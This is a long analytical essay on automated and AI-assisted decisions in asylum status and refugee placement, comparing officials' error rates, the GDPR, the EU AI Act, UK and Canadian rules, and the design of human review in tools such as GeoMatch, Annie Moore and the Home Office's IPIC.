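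The objection based on dignity would apply even to an accurate algorithm. Respecting people means dealing with them as individuals who can explain themselves, but a score treats them as members of a category. Huq replies that a hurried official who airs people's failings and ranks them against each other may be more humiliating than an impersonal program. British practice gives this some support. Tuckett's inspectors found interviewers asking applicants to limit their answers, and the legal charity Asylum Aid complains that people seeking asylum are already "treated as cases to be processed".

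Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that human flaws don't show that machines would decide better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. That seems right about the interview, where an applicant may have to describe a rape or the death of a child. It is less clear that dignity requires a person to make the final decision. A patient interview followed by an automated decision could be more respectful than a brusque interview followed by an official's signature.

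### How much depends on who decides

The main case for giving software more authority is that officials decide slowly, inconsistently and often badly. *Automating Asylum* (2026) reports that an EU strategy in January 2026 promised digital tools to improve the "quality, consistency and timeliness" of asylum decisions. The paper accepts AI for administrative tasks as long as each case is still assessed individually and the assessment can be challenged.

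The best-known evidence on consistency comes from the United States. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, as well as decisions on appeal. In one regional office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from 0% to 68% depending on the officer. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance with one judge and an 88% chance with another. The judge's gender and previous work also affected the chance of success, as did the quality of the applicant's lawyer.

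Comparisons within one office or court are the strongest evidence because clerks often assigned cases at random. Judges who hear many randomly assigned Colombian cases should receive a similar mix of strong and weak ones, so the two Miami judges could hardly both have been right. Comparisons between cities are weaker because different people live in each. Chinese applicants won 76% of cases in Orlando and 7% in Atlanta (JURIST, 2007), but some of that gap may come from differences in the applicants' claims.

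Software can decide similar cases alike, which is an argument for giving it the final say, but consistent decisions can still be wrong. The figures show that some judges were wrong, but not which ones. Suppose developers trained software on equal numbers of cases from the two Miami judges, and nothing in the files distinguished strong claims from weak ones. The software would give every applicant a 46.5% chance. If it refused everyone below 50%, it would consistently refuse all applicants, including every genuine refugee.

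Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and more independent appeals rather than quotas for judges. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, whom the Stanford Law Review asked to respond, also cautioned against drastic remedies, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

### How often officials get it wrong

Britain publishes unusually detailed figures on the quality of asylum decisions. The National Audit Office reported that 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025 had "significant or fail errors", though a decision with such errors can still reach the correct outcome. In Tuckett's figures for the year to October 2025, 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory, 40% were unsatisfactory but reached the correct outcome, and 6% were unsatisfactory and wrong. The Home Office's own analysis for the same year found that 62%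 were satisfactory, and inspectors couldn't reconcile the two sets of figures.

Tuckett also reports a much worse result from August and September 2025, when a Home Office team checked 47 of 348 decisions to grant protection and found that 37 of them, or 79%, contained too little evidence and were therefore likely to be incorrect. Tuckett cautions that this was "only one limited exercise". Even if the team chose the cases at random, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 88%. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 6% from routine sampling, though the 47 cases may not have been typical, or the team may have applied a stricter test. Too little evidence in a file also doesn't prove that the person wasn't a refugee.

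Mistakes go against applicants too. The Home Office reviews a limited number of refusals before they reach a tribunal. Of the refusals it withdrew at that stage in 2024, 74% were incorrect or partly flawed.

None of these figures compares officials with software, so they can't show that software would do better. They also reflect officials' working conditions. In 2023 the Home Office quickly hired over 800 decision makers without testing them for the skills they needed, and it introduced a standard two-hour interview. Over three-quarters of the decision makers who answered the inspectors' survey disagreed that two hours were enough. Between July 2019 and December 2020, when interviews had no time limit, quality was notably higher, and the department met its target in some quarters. Other things changed too, but the department has made better decisions without automating them, so improving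 officials' working conditions is a serious alternative to software.

### Delay as a harm

Waiting harms people even if the decision is right. Asylum seekers in Britain spend long periods unable to work, and integration becomes harder for those who eventually receive protection. Refugee charities link delay to ill-health and homelessness, according to Big Issue's *UK asylum system delays and inefficiencies found to be 'wasting public funds'*. Auditors followed 5,000 people's claims for almost three years, and 56% still had no final outcome, according to the National Audit Office's *Four critical requirements needed for a fair, efficient asylum system*. A slightly less accurate procedure that decides in a week could therefore do less harm overall.

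The time software would save depends on where in the process people are waiting. In 2023 the Home Office made more than four times as many initial decisions as in 2022, without automating them. The backlog moved to the appeal tribunals, and more newly recognised refugees asked local councils for homelessness help because they had to leave their asylum housing within 28 days. In the same sample of 5,000, 41% of people still had open claims but were not waiting for an appeal decision or a ruling on further evidence. Many people get stuck after a refusal because the government can't remove them. Faster refusals would not help them, but faster correct grants would let people start work and move out of asylum housing sooner.

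### The sceptics' own limits

Huq considers accuracy, participation, reasons, individual judgement and the wider effects on society, and finds that none justifies a general right to a human decision. Huq would prefer a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", under which people could challenge software that uses flawed data or falls short of common standards of performance. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the existing European right has failed on all counts, including accuracy and dignity, and calls for other ways to foster human agency.

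Even a sceptic might leave refugee status decisions to people. Huq thinks machine decisions are inappropriate where historical data are too thin, where there is no measurable result to predict, or where the decision has an ethical element. All three limits apply to refugee status, because nobody has reliable records of who was in danger, and whether mistreatment amounts to persecution is partly a moral question. The third limit has become more debatable since 2020 because language models can produce long discussions of moral questions. The first two remain, because those discussions don't provide a record of which past decisions were right.

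A right to a human decision might also rest on grounds other than those Huq tests. Shany (2023) examines how new human rights have won recognition and finds that their advocates relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Political support may change, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public, which prefers human decisions, could eventually demand decisions by AI instead.

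### Automating part of status determination

Kinchin and Mougouei ask whether AI could support or partly replace officials' assessments of credibility, meaning whether to believe an applicant. Under the usual reading of the Refugee Convention, a "well-founded fear" requires that the applicant is afraid and that the fear has an objective basis. Officials are bad at judging whether applicants are afraid, because trauma affects memory and people express fear differently. Software that is supposed to read emotions does not solve this problem. In *Intelligent Borders*, Amoroso also doubts that AI can fully assess subjective fear.

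Kinchin and Mougouei propose that refugee status should depend only on objective risk. AI could then search large amounts of information about countries and help corroborate applicants' accounts, and there would be less need to judge their feelings. But Kinchin and Mougouei warn that more powerful fact-checking might shift the burden of proof onto applicants. A person whose village appears in no database could look less credible just because the software had confirmed other people's stories.

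The proposal would remove one doubtful judgement, but much of the credibility problem would remain, because objective risk often depends on facts that only the applicant can report. The revised test would still require a judgement about whether to believe an applicant who says the police are looking for her. In an interview with Tse (2025), in *The ‘life-changing’ risks of AI replacing human reasoning*, Kinchin accepted that AI can help officials but insisted that a person should always make the final decision.

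### Positions in between

One compromise lets software grant applications but never refuse them. Since 2018, Canada has used software to sort temporary visa applications. The simplest, such as those from people who have previously held a Canadian visa without incident, can go through without further human review, but only an officer can refuse an application. Australia also grants some straightforward visas automatically. Neither arrangement covers asylum, according to Kinchin. Extending one to asylum would fit the view that a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong grant, and would free officials for harder cases. However, officials would know that the software had not granted the remaining cases, and might doubt those applicants before reading their files. Applicants whose records resemble past successes would also get answers sooner than others with equally good claims. A government worried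 by the 37 doubtful British grants would also hesitate because software might grant claims on weak evidence much faster than officials do.

Software could instead decide first, with a human hearing any appeal. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, reported that an Estonian team was designing such a system for claims of up to €7,000, though Kinchin notes that the Estonian justice ministry later denied developing an AI judge. The software would have the final say in every case that wasn't appealed. Provisional Home Office data suggest that 68% of people refused asylum in 2024–25 appealed. If software had made those refusals, no human would have reviewed almost a third of them. Some people who didn't appeal may have had weak claims, but others may have lacked a lawyer, as legal aid is scarce in parts of Britain.

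An official can also decide first and have software check the decision. The software might flag a refusal that overlooks part of the transcript, or a judge who grants far fewer Colombian claims than colleagues do, and a second official would review what it flags. This addresses the inconsistency found in *Refugee Roulette* while leaving the decision with people. It could also cover far more cases than the Home Office's routine quality checks, which aim to sample 2% of decisions. The risk is that officials will decide more like their colleagues to avoid being flagged, even though the unusual judge may be right. When people instead check software's recommendations, they often miss its errors.

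Refugees could also make the final decision about where they are placed. Software would recommend regions, and each family would accept one or choose another with room. Families could then use their own knowledge, although places are limited and one family's choice may rule out another's. This arrangement wouldn't work for refugee status, because applicants can't rule on their own claims.

### Why placement and refugee status may need different answers

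In law, an applicant either meets the definition of a refugee or doesn't, however hard it is to find out. A government can't justify refusing a genuine refugee by pointing to better results for others. By contrast, the choice of where to place a refugee family usually has several acceptable answers. A family may do reasonably well in any of five regions, and sending it to its second-best region so that another family can have a slot may be fair. An algorithm that maximises the combined result for many families is designed to make such trade-offs, but they would be wrong in deciding who is a refugee.

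Mistakes in placement are also easier to measure and usually easier to repair. Officials can see who found work, and in some countries a family can move. In the Swiss trial, GeoMatch replaced a nearly random process and officers nearly always followed it, so letting it decide alone would have removed little human judgement. People would still be accountable for choosing the goal, such as maximising employment or keeping relatives together, and that choice affects every family at once.

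The case for a human decision is stronger when a placement could be dangerous. A woman who has fled a violent husband may need to stay out of a particular region, even if she would have a good chance of finding work there. The software can't rule out that region unless someone has asked her about it, and she may tell an official only if she believes her answer will change where she is sent.

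## What the law says about decisions made by machines

Laws differ on whether software may make such decisions alone. The European Union bans this with exceptions, Britain has allowed much of it since February 2026, and Canada allows it where the stakes are low. A ban would achieve little if a government could comply by having an official click "approve", so the law also needs a test of whether the official was involved enough in the decision.

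### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions about individuals that are based "solely" on automated processing and that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Refusing asylum clearly has legal effects. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how they will do at work, and GeoMatch does something close to this.

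Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, but it works as a ban whether or not anyone invokes it, as Dutch state secretaries Van Marum and Struycken (2025) explained in answers to their parliament. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions, which apply when a contract makes the automated decision necessary, a law permits it, or the person explicitly consents. Refugees have no contract with the immigration authority and can hardly consent freely, so a government would need a law. Asylum files also contain a lot of data on religion, health, politics and sexual orientation, which a fully automated decision may use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

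National laws use the exception sparingly. Germany's administrative procedure act lets software issue a decision alone only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. Choosing a town for a family usually involves discretion. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR lets public bodies automate decisions that their public tasks require, unless the decisions are based on profiling. It seems likely that a placement affects people enough to fall under Article 22. If it does, the Dutch procedure is lawful only because a COA employee chooses the region.

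### When a score is already the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had turned the applicant down. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number, but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse in almost every case. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would be answerable under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would say that it had decided nothing.

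An official's signature doesn't prove that a person made the decision. If COA employees hardly ever chose a region other than the three GeoMatch recommended, a court could find that the software had decided against the other 32, even though an employee chose among the three.

The Court has not said how strong the influence must be, or whether the ruling applies in full when the same agency runs the software and makes the decision. In that case, there is less reason to worry that nobody can explain the score, since one organisation holds all the information. Evasion is at least as serious a concern, because an agency could avoid Article 22 simply by adding a clerk at the end of the process.

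Dutch lawyers disagree about tools that only select people for closer examination. Pels Rijcken, the law firm that acts as the Dutch State Advocate, considered such a tool at the tax administration and thought that using profiling to pick a tax return or application for manual review was probably already a decision that significantly affects the person. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, was later more permissive. It advised that agencies may select people this way without a special law if they examine the risk of discrimination beforehand, re-examine it periodically, and have a person meaningfully judge whether the selection has any consequences.

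The German plan to use patterns in old asylum claims to set how closely officials examine new ones would raise the same question. On the State Advocate's reading, the software would have made a decision before any official opened the file. That reading seems better when being selected means a harsher interview or months of extra waiting, because a fair decision later doesn't undo either.

The Court of Justice had already considered automated screening in 2017, in its opinion on a planned agreement to send airline passenger data to Canada (Opinion 1/15). Canadian software would have compared passengers with databases and preset models of suspicious travel. The Court noted that such analysis has a margin of error. It required the models to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person to re-examine each match before the authorities took any measure against the passenger. This review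 didn't have to cover passengers whom the software hadn't flagged. In a 2022 ruling on the EU's own passenger-data rules (C-817/19), the Court added that staff need clear criteria for the review, and it ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human review. Because these rulings rest on fundamental rights rather than Article 22, they may help asylum seekers even where lawyers dispute whether a flag is a "decision".

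### The AI Act's oversight rules

The EU AI Act regulates the software as well as its use. It lists certain uses as "high-risk", meaning lawful but subject to extra requirements. For migration, the list covers lie detectors, assessments of the risk a person poses, tools that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and tools that detect or identify people.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on what the developer intends the system to do, so adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. A developer can claim an exemption for software that does a narrow or preparatory task, or that only improves work a person has finished, but never for software that profiles people.

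For example, the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* treats a tool as high-risk if it judges whether an applicant's story is plausible, but exempts one that only transcribes the interview or writes a neutral summary. The exemption does not apply if the summary adds anything the applicant didn't say or links the account to the law. The Commission also treats a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's claim to care benefits, even though the handler remains responsible for the final decision. A chatbot that answered a Dutch caseworker's questions about a particular asylum claim would be very similar.

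None of the Commission's migration examples is a system that recommends where a refugee should live. The asylum entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses covers eligibility for a status, and the list is exhaustive. A lawyer might argue that placement belongs under the entry on essential public benefits, since it usually comes with housing, but that entry is also about eligibility. So GeoMatch may fall outside the Act's oversight rules, and Article 22 of the GDPR would then provide most of the legal protection.

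For systems on the list, the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the people overseeing them must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

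A system can meet all five requirements even if the officials who use it never exercise these abilities. Article 26 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring agencies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing each case.

No one may act on a match from face recognition or another system that identifies people at a distance until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can drop this requirement for migration, border control, asylum and law enforcement if the requirement is considered disproportionate. The explanatory recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the exception only by the "specificities" of those areas. It also says that the check need not cause unnecessary delay, that the person operating the system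 can be one of the two, and that automatic logs may be enough to record it. If the check is that light, a government will struggle to show that it is disproportionate when a false match could lead to someone being detained or removed.

None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules for migration, which were due in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, under which the rules for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then must comply only if their designs change significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An asylum chatbot that an agency introduced in 2025 and has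 not changed significantly could therefore run without meeting these duties until August 2030.

### What the Dutch authority expects of a reviewer

European data protection guidelines say that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025), a consultation text from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the most detailed account of what this means in practice, with fifteen components in four groups.

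The first group concerns the reviewer. Reviewers should be able to consider all relevant factors, including those the software never received. Software may treat an enormous sum as a sign of fraud where a person sees a misplaced comma. Reviewers also need discretion to judge in their own way, which is difficult because an impression from an interview is hard to defend against a precise score. Finally, they need the competence to make the decision without the software and to understand how it reaches its results. If one person can't have both kinds of knowledge, a team can share the work.

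Five components concern the technology:

- The interface should not push people towards a conclusion. A risk score in red suggests guilt before anyone has looked at the file.
- The amount of data should be enough for a decision without overwhelming the reviewer.
- Data need context, since a score of 0.5 means little unless the reviewer knows what it rests on and how it compares with others.
- The order matters because people anchor on whatever they see first.
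- Work should not become routine. Agencies can mix in cases that the software did not select, or have reviewers decide some cases without it.

The next group of components concerns the process. Checking a finished output is usually less meaningful than being involved earlier, though a thorough final analysis can be enough. The authority sets no minimum time for a review because the right amount depends on the decision, but it regards daily targets as a warning sign. Reviewers must have the power to overrule the software and be able to use it without fear. Polish employment offices received a handbook stating that the system would record every correction, and staff rarely went against the algorithm. The last component is support, such as colleagues to consult and someone to confide in.

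The organisation should also document its policy and involve reviewers when it implements the system. Training should cover the software's errors and how to reject its output. Testing and monitoring should include tracking how often reviewers disagree with the software and planting wrong outputs to see whether anyone notices. The authority cautions that monitoring can itself make reviewers less willing to question the software.

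The authority finalised the document in July 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes the same four groups and the same interest in override rates. The document is still guidance, and the consultation text says that it is not a checklist. According to the authority's summary of the consultation, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), respondents asked for clarity about the document's legal status, what counts as a "decision" and when a decision affects someone significantly. The final version leaves those questions open, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

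Still, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens enforces the GDPR and has begun to use its own criteria. Its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* cites them in explaining why it wanted the Dutch tax administration to draw up a plan for its selection tools. One concern was that the tax administration could not always show that a person had meaningfully judged the cases its software picked out.

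### Britain's permission with safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. A "significant decision" is still one with legal or similarly significant effects, and it counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision comes from profiling.

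The main change is that an organisation may now let software make significant decisions alone if it provides safeguards, including notice and a way to contest the result. Software still may not make these decisions alone using sensitive data, such as religion, health or ethnic origin, unless the person gives explicit consent or there is both a legal basis and a substantial public interest. Most asylum claims involve such data, so a British government would still need a law that allowed software to refuse them alone. A tool that chose where to place refugees using only age, family size and work history would probably need only the safeguards.

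The Act doesn't define "meaningful". Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which kinds of involvement count, and a government could use this power to approve minimal review for its own departments. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, gave more detail in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which predates the Act. Under this guidance, reviewers must not routinely apply the software's recommendation. They must weigh and interpret it, consider all available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. A court would probably find the guidance persuasive but isn't bound by it.

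### Canada's scale of impact

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the civil service, issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive also covers software that only assists an official. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire that assigns it one of four impact levels. Decisions at level I have little impact and are easy to reverse, while those at level IV have very large, irreversible effects. Software may decide alone at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision.

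The directive is an internal policy that binds departments, not a statute that gives refugees rights. The immigration department's practice of leaving every refusal to an officer is also a policy. Canada's immigration act allows officers to use automated systems to make decisions, so the department could change its practice without asking Parliament. The department's rule doesn't apply to the Immigration and Refugee Board, a separate tribunal that hears the cases of most people who claim asylum inside Canada.

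Canadian courts have so far paid more attention to the decision than to the software. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a work permit objected to the department's use of Chinook, a tool that gathers information from application files. The Federal Court answered that an officer had made the decision, and that it would review whether the decision was reasonable regardless of whether AI had played a part. The Court of Justice took nearly the opposite approach in *SCHUFA*, where it examined how the final decision had been produced.

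### An official who approves 95% in under a minute

Suppose an official receives a recommended region for each refugee family, approves 95% of the recommendations and spends less than a minute on each. The laws give different answers:

| Rule | Does the official's review count? | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Doubtful; depends on what the official knows and considers | Unlawful unless a specific law permits it |
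| AI Act | No effect on whether the tool is high-risk | If placement is covered, breaches of the oversight rules are possible from December 2027 |
| UK Act of 2025 | Doubtful, especially as the recommendation comes from profiling | Lawful with safeguards, unless the tool uses sensitive data |
| Canadian directive | Probably, since a person makes the final decision | Matters only at levels III and IV |

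The 95% approval rate alone doesn't show whether the review works. An official who changes 50 of 1,000 recommendations may have caught every unsuitable one if there were 50, but missed at least 150 if there were 200. Officers in the Swiss trial followed nearly all recommendations, including the randomly drawn ones, so a high approval rate can't show that officials agree with the software on the merits. The authority's planted errors would be a much better test. If the official catches most of them in under a minute, the review works.

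The minute is more worrying, because nobody can read an interview report in that time. It could be enough for a caseworker who had already met the family, knew where their relatives lived and had thought about which regions would suit them. Article 22 would then probably not apply, whatever the approval rate, because most of the human contribution would have come before the final click. But if an official sees only a name and three regions on a screen, and has no power to choose another region, the decision is automated under both EU and British law.

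Courts have not ruled on the cases in between, and no court appears to have decided one about refugee placement. The nearest rulings concern employment. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic. An Austrian case about the public employment service's software for estimating jobseekers' chances of finding work is closer to GeoMatch. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the court required training and instructions so that staff would not accept the software's results uncritically.

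The Uber ruling also shows that the agency would have to prove the official's review was meaningful. The GDPR requires the agency to demonstrate that it complies, which would be hard with a log that contains only approvals and times. Notes of what the official considered and the reasons for the 5% of changes would help. Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so careful work on the 50 families whose placement the official changed doesn't make the review of the other 950 meaningful.

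Giving officials more time for each case would not require many staff. GeoMatch is expected to help place 35,000 refugees each year. Even if each refugee had a separate case, spending twenty minutes on each would take about 11,700 hours, the work of roughly seven full-time officials. An agency could also respond by telling staff to change more placements, which would improve its statistics but send some families to worse places for no reason.

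## What an official can do with a recommendation

Guidance on meaningful review describes a good reviewer, but an official's influence depends on which buttons are on the screen, when the recommendation appears, and how much extra work it takes to disagree. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) uses "quasi-automation" for systems in which people merely rubber-stamp what software has in effect decided. One of Wagner's examples is police searches of airline passengers flagged by software. Officers may ignore a flag, but Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that they do, partly because police forces use the searches to calibrate the software. He also cites a figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

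In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) distinguish real review from rubber-stamping by asking which options reviewers have, what data they see, whether they have enough time, and how accountable they are for the result. Governments rarely publish this information, but researchers and campaigners have obtained some of it for the Dutch and British systems.

### The Dutch workflow

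Before 2016, the Netherlands spread refugees across municipalities by population, without considering work. In 2016, COA introduced interviews that, according to Alajak and colleagues, covered "hard" criteria, such as job opportunities, close relatives and medical advice, and "soft" ones, such as extended family or ties to a region. The interviewer then drafted a recommendation, generally based on the interview.

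The employee now uses GeoMatch after interviewing the refugee and before the draft is written. The software suggests three regions, and the employee may add up to three more. A separate decision maker then picks one of these regions.

According to COA's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a COA employee decides where the refugee will live. Alajak and colleagues conclude that employees' role has shrunk. These claims can both be true because they concern different employees. The decision maker has full authority over the list, but the interviewer, who has met the family, used to draft the recommendation and now adds options to the software's. An interviewer who thinks a widow should live near her sister in Groningen can add Groningen to the list, but a colleague who has never spoken to the widow may choose one of the software's regions instead.

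Nobody outside COA knows how often that happens. Alajak and colleagues worked from official documents and did not interview staff, so their study describes what the procedure allows but cannot show how staff apply it. Decision makers may nearly always accept the interviewer's additions, or they may treat them as sentimental exceptions to a list that looks scientific.

The interviewer sees the software's three suggested regions before writing down any others, and may anchor on them. COA could easily fix this by asking for the interviewer's choice before showing the suggestions. That would also create a record of how often staff disagree with the software when they haven't seen its suggestions.

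Employees also aren't told which factors drove the result. GeoMatch's developers agreed with COA not to show staff the charts that rank the software's inputs, because "focusing too much on individual predictions would present an incomplete picture" of COA's aims. Alajak and colleagues object that employees therefore can't challenge the reasoning or explain it to a refugee. They are right, but sharing the charts would do little to fix this, because the charts don't show why the software picked a region for a particular family.

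The family's estimated chance of work in each region would help more than a bare list of three regions, which doesn't show how much the chances differ. If the chance is 0.31 in the software's first choice and 0.30 near the sister, the interviewer can easily justify placing the family near her. If the chances are 0.31 and 0.12, the choice is much harder, and the refugee might want to know that before giving an opinion.

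According to the register, COA asks employees for a reason only when they depart from the algorithm's advice, and it records the reason so that it can improve the algorithm. Every month, it also checks how many recommendations staff follow, the recommendations' quality and speed, and whether there are signs of discrimination.

### Annie Moore: changing the problem as well as the answer

HIAS, an American resettlement agency, has used a placement tool that gives staff much more control. The tool, Annie Moore, is named after the first immigrant on record at Ellis Island. Trapp, Teytelboym and colleagues (2018), in *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement*, developed it with HIAS staff, who received the first version in May 2018. Before that, staff placed families one at a time, trying to remember which of about twenty local offices had housing, English classes or speakers of a particular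 language. They missed things or had to compromise. In 2017, placements broke the agency's own matching criteria 38 times, including 26 times over language support.

Annie proposes places for a whole batch of families at once. Each family appears as a tile under a location, and staff can do several things with it:

- They can drag the tile to another location and watch the family's score change, along with the expected number of employed refugees across the batch.
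- If the new location lacks something the family needs, the tile turns red and staff can open a list of what is missing.
- They can raise or lower a location's capacity.
- They can lock a family in place and have the software rearrange everyone else around it.

The lock is the most important of these. It lets a HIAS employee fix one family's place and have the software recalculate the best places for all the others, whereas a Dutch interviewer can add a region to a list. In the earlier two-family example, the software sends family 1 to its second-best place, B. If an employee locks family 1 into A because a cousin lives there, the total falls from 0.85 to 0.65. The employee can see this drop and decide whether living near the cousin is worth it. With more families and places, the software would recover some of the loss by moving other families.

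The display is biased because it shows how each move changes the employment total but not the benefit of placing a family near relatives. An employee who repeatedly sees the total drop may become reluctant to make further changes, even if the earlier ones were sensible.

Staff can also build their knowledge into the software's rules. When Trapp and colleagues set the software only to maximise employment, it sent many single refugees to just three locations and much larger families elsewhere, which an agency might reject as unfair. They then required a minimum average family size at each location. With moderate minimums, the predicted employment gains were still well over 20%. When the same fault keeps recurring, a rule is better than relying on staff to notice and correct it each time.

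Trapp and colleagues write that HIAS has "complete discretion" to rematch families. Their main evidence of benefit is a backtest on 2017 arrivals, which predicted 22% to 38% more employment. The backtest can't show whether changes made by staff help, because it assumes every family goes where the software recommends.

### One click to accept

Britain's IPIC software helps the Home Office choose people for immigration enforcement, including some whose asylum claims have failed. It applies rules written by people and does not learn from data. *Immigration AI in 2025* (Kapadia, 2025) cites a Guardian report that IPIC covered about 41,000 people subject to removal action.

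Most of what is known about the review step comes from redacted training guides and other documents that the Home Office released after freedom-of-information requests. The campaign group Privacy International analysed them in a complaint to the data protection regulator, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025). A manager sets up a group of caseworkers for one kind of action, and the software recommends people to the group for that action. The actions appear to include preparing someone's removal, detaining them when they next report to the authorities, and passing their details to another public body. In some versions, managers can move people up the queue by age or nationality. The Home Office's equality assessment describes using filters to find people for charter flights.

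The caseworker sees tabs on the person's documents, family, vulnerability, barriers to removal and "harm", and can accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold. In most versions of the tool, accepting and rejecting differ like this:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | Chosen from a menu, with optional comments |
| Time to change one's mind | 5 days | 20 days |
| Other work | Enter the action in the main casework system | In at least one version, update other systems so that the recommendation doesn't return |

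The Home Office says it collects reasons for rejections to find faults in the rules and data. That is sensible, and COA does the same. But a caseworker with a long queue soon learns that only rejections have to be explained. The time limits are harder to justify. Someone who wrongly accepts a recommendation has a quarter as long to notice the mistake as someone who wrongly rejects one, although a wrong acceptance is the mistake that can put a person in detention. If the periods have to differ, the one for acceptances should be longer.

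The menu of reasons has not worked well either. A Home Office evaluation found that staff disproportionately chose the option for a reason not on the list, which leaves designers without the actual reason. The evaluation also recorded an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working. Privacy International treats this as a sign of rubber-stamping. It could be, but caseworkers would also accept more recommendations if the recommendations had improved.

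The guides give caseworkers little instruction on how to review a case. Some tell them to check IPIC and two other databases, without explaining what to look for or how to weigh it, and the guide on people who report to the authorities gives no instructions. To detain someone lawfully, an official must estimate how long removal will take, assess the risk the person poses, and consider illness and other vulnerabilities. The Home Office publishes general instructions on detention, but Privacy International found that none of the relevant policy documents mentions IPIC, so caseworkers apparently have no guidance on how much weight to give its recommendation to detain.

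### The complaint and the Home Office's position

Privacy International filed its complaint on 18 August 2025. It argues that people subject to IPIC don't know how the tool uses their data, that its legal basis is unclear, and that the human review may be too weak to count. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the complaint asks the regulator to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in IPIC and in a second tool, which reviews electronic tags, or at least to make both comply with the law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was investigating. As of December 2026, the regulator does not appear to have announced an outcome.

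In correspondence before Computer Weekly published its story, the Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that staff are "encouraged to reject the recommendation where they deem the action is not appropriate". Accepting a recommendation has no effect until a caseworker enters the action in the main system. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* reports that the Home Office, replying to a wider report by Open Rights Group, said AI does not replace human decisions.

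The ICO has already considered IPIC once, in November 2024, when it sided with the Home Office in a dispute over which documents the department could withhold. Its decision also stated, without explanation, that IPIC makes no automated decisions and involves no profiling, although the Home Office's own privacy assessment had accepted that it does involve profiling. The ruling concerned freedom of information, so it doesn't settle the complaint.

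Privacy International has strong evidence about how the screen is designed but weak evidence about how caseworkers use it. The documents don't show what share of recommendations staff accept, how long they spend on each, or how many accepted recommendations turn out to be wrong. The Home Office could answer the charge of rubber-stamping by publishing those figures. Its main argument against disclosure is that migrants would game the system. That argument applies to the rules that trigger a recommendation, but hardly at all to the average time spent on a review.

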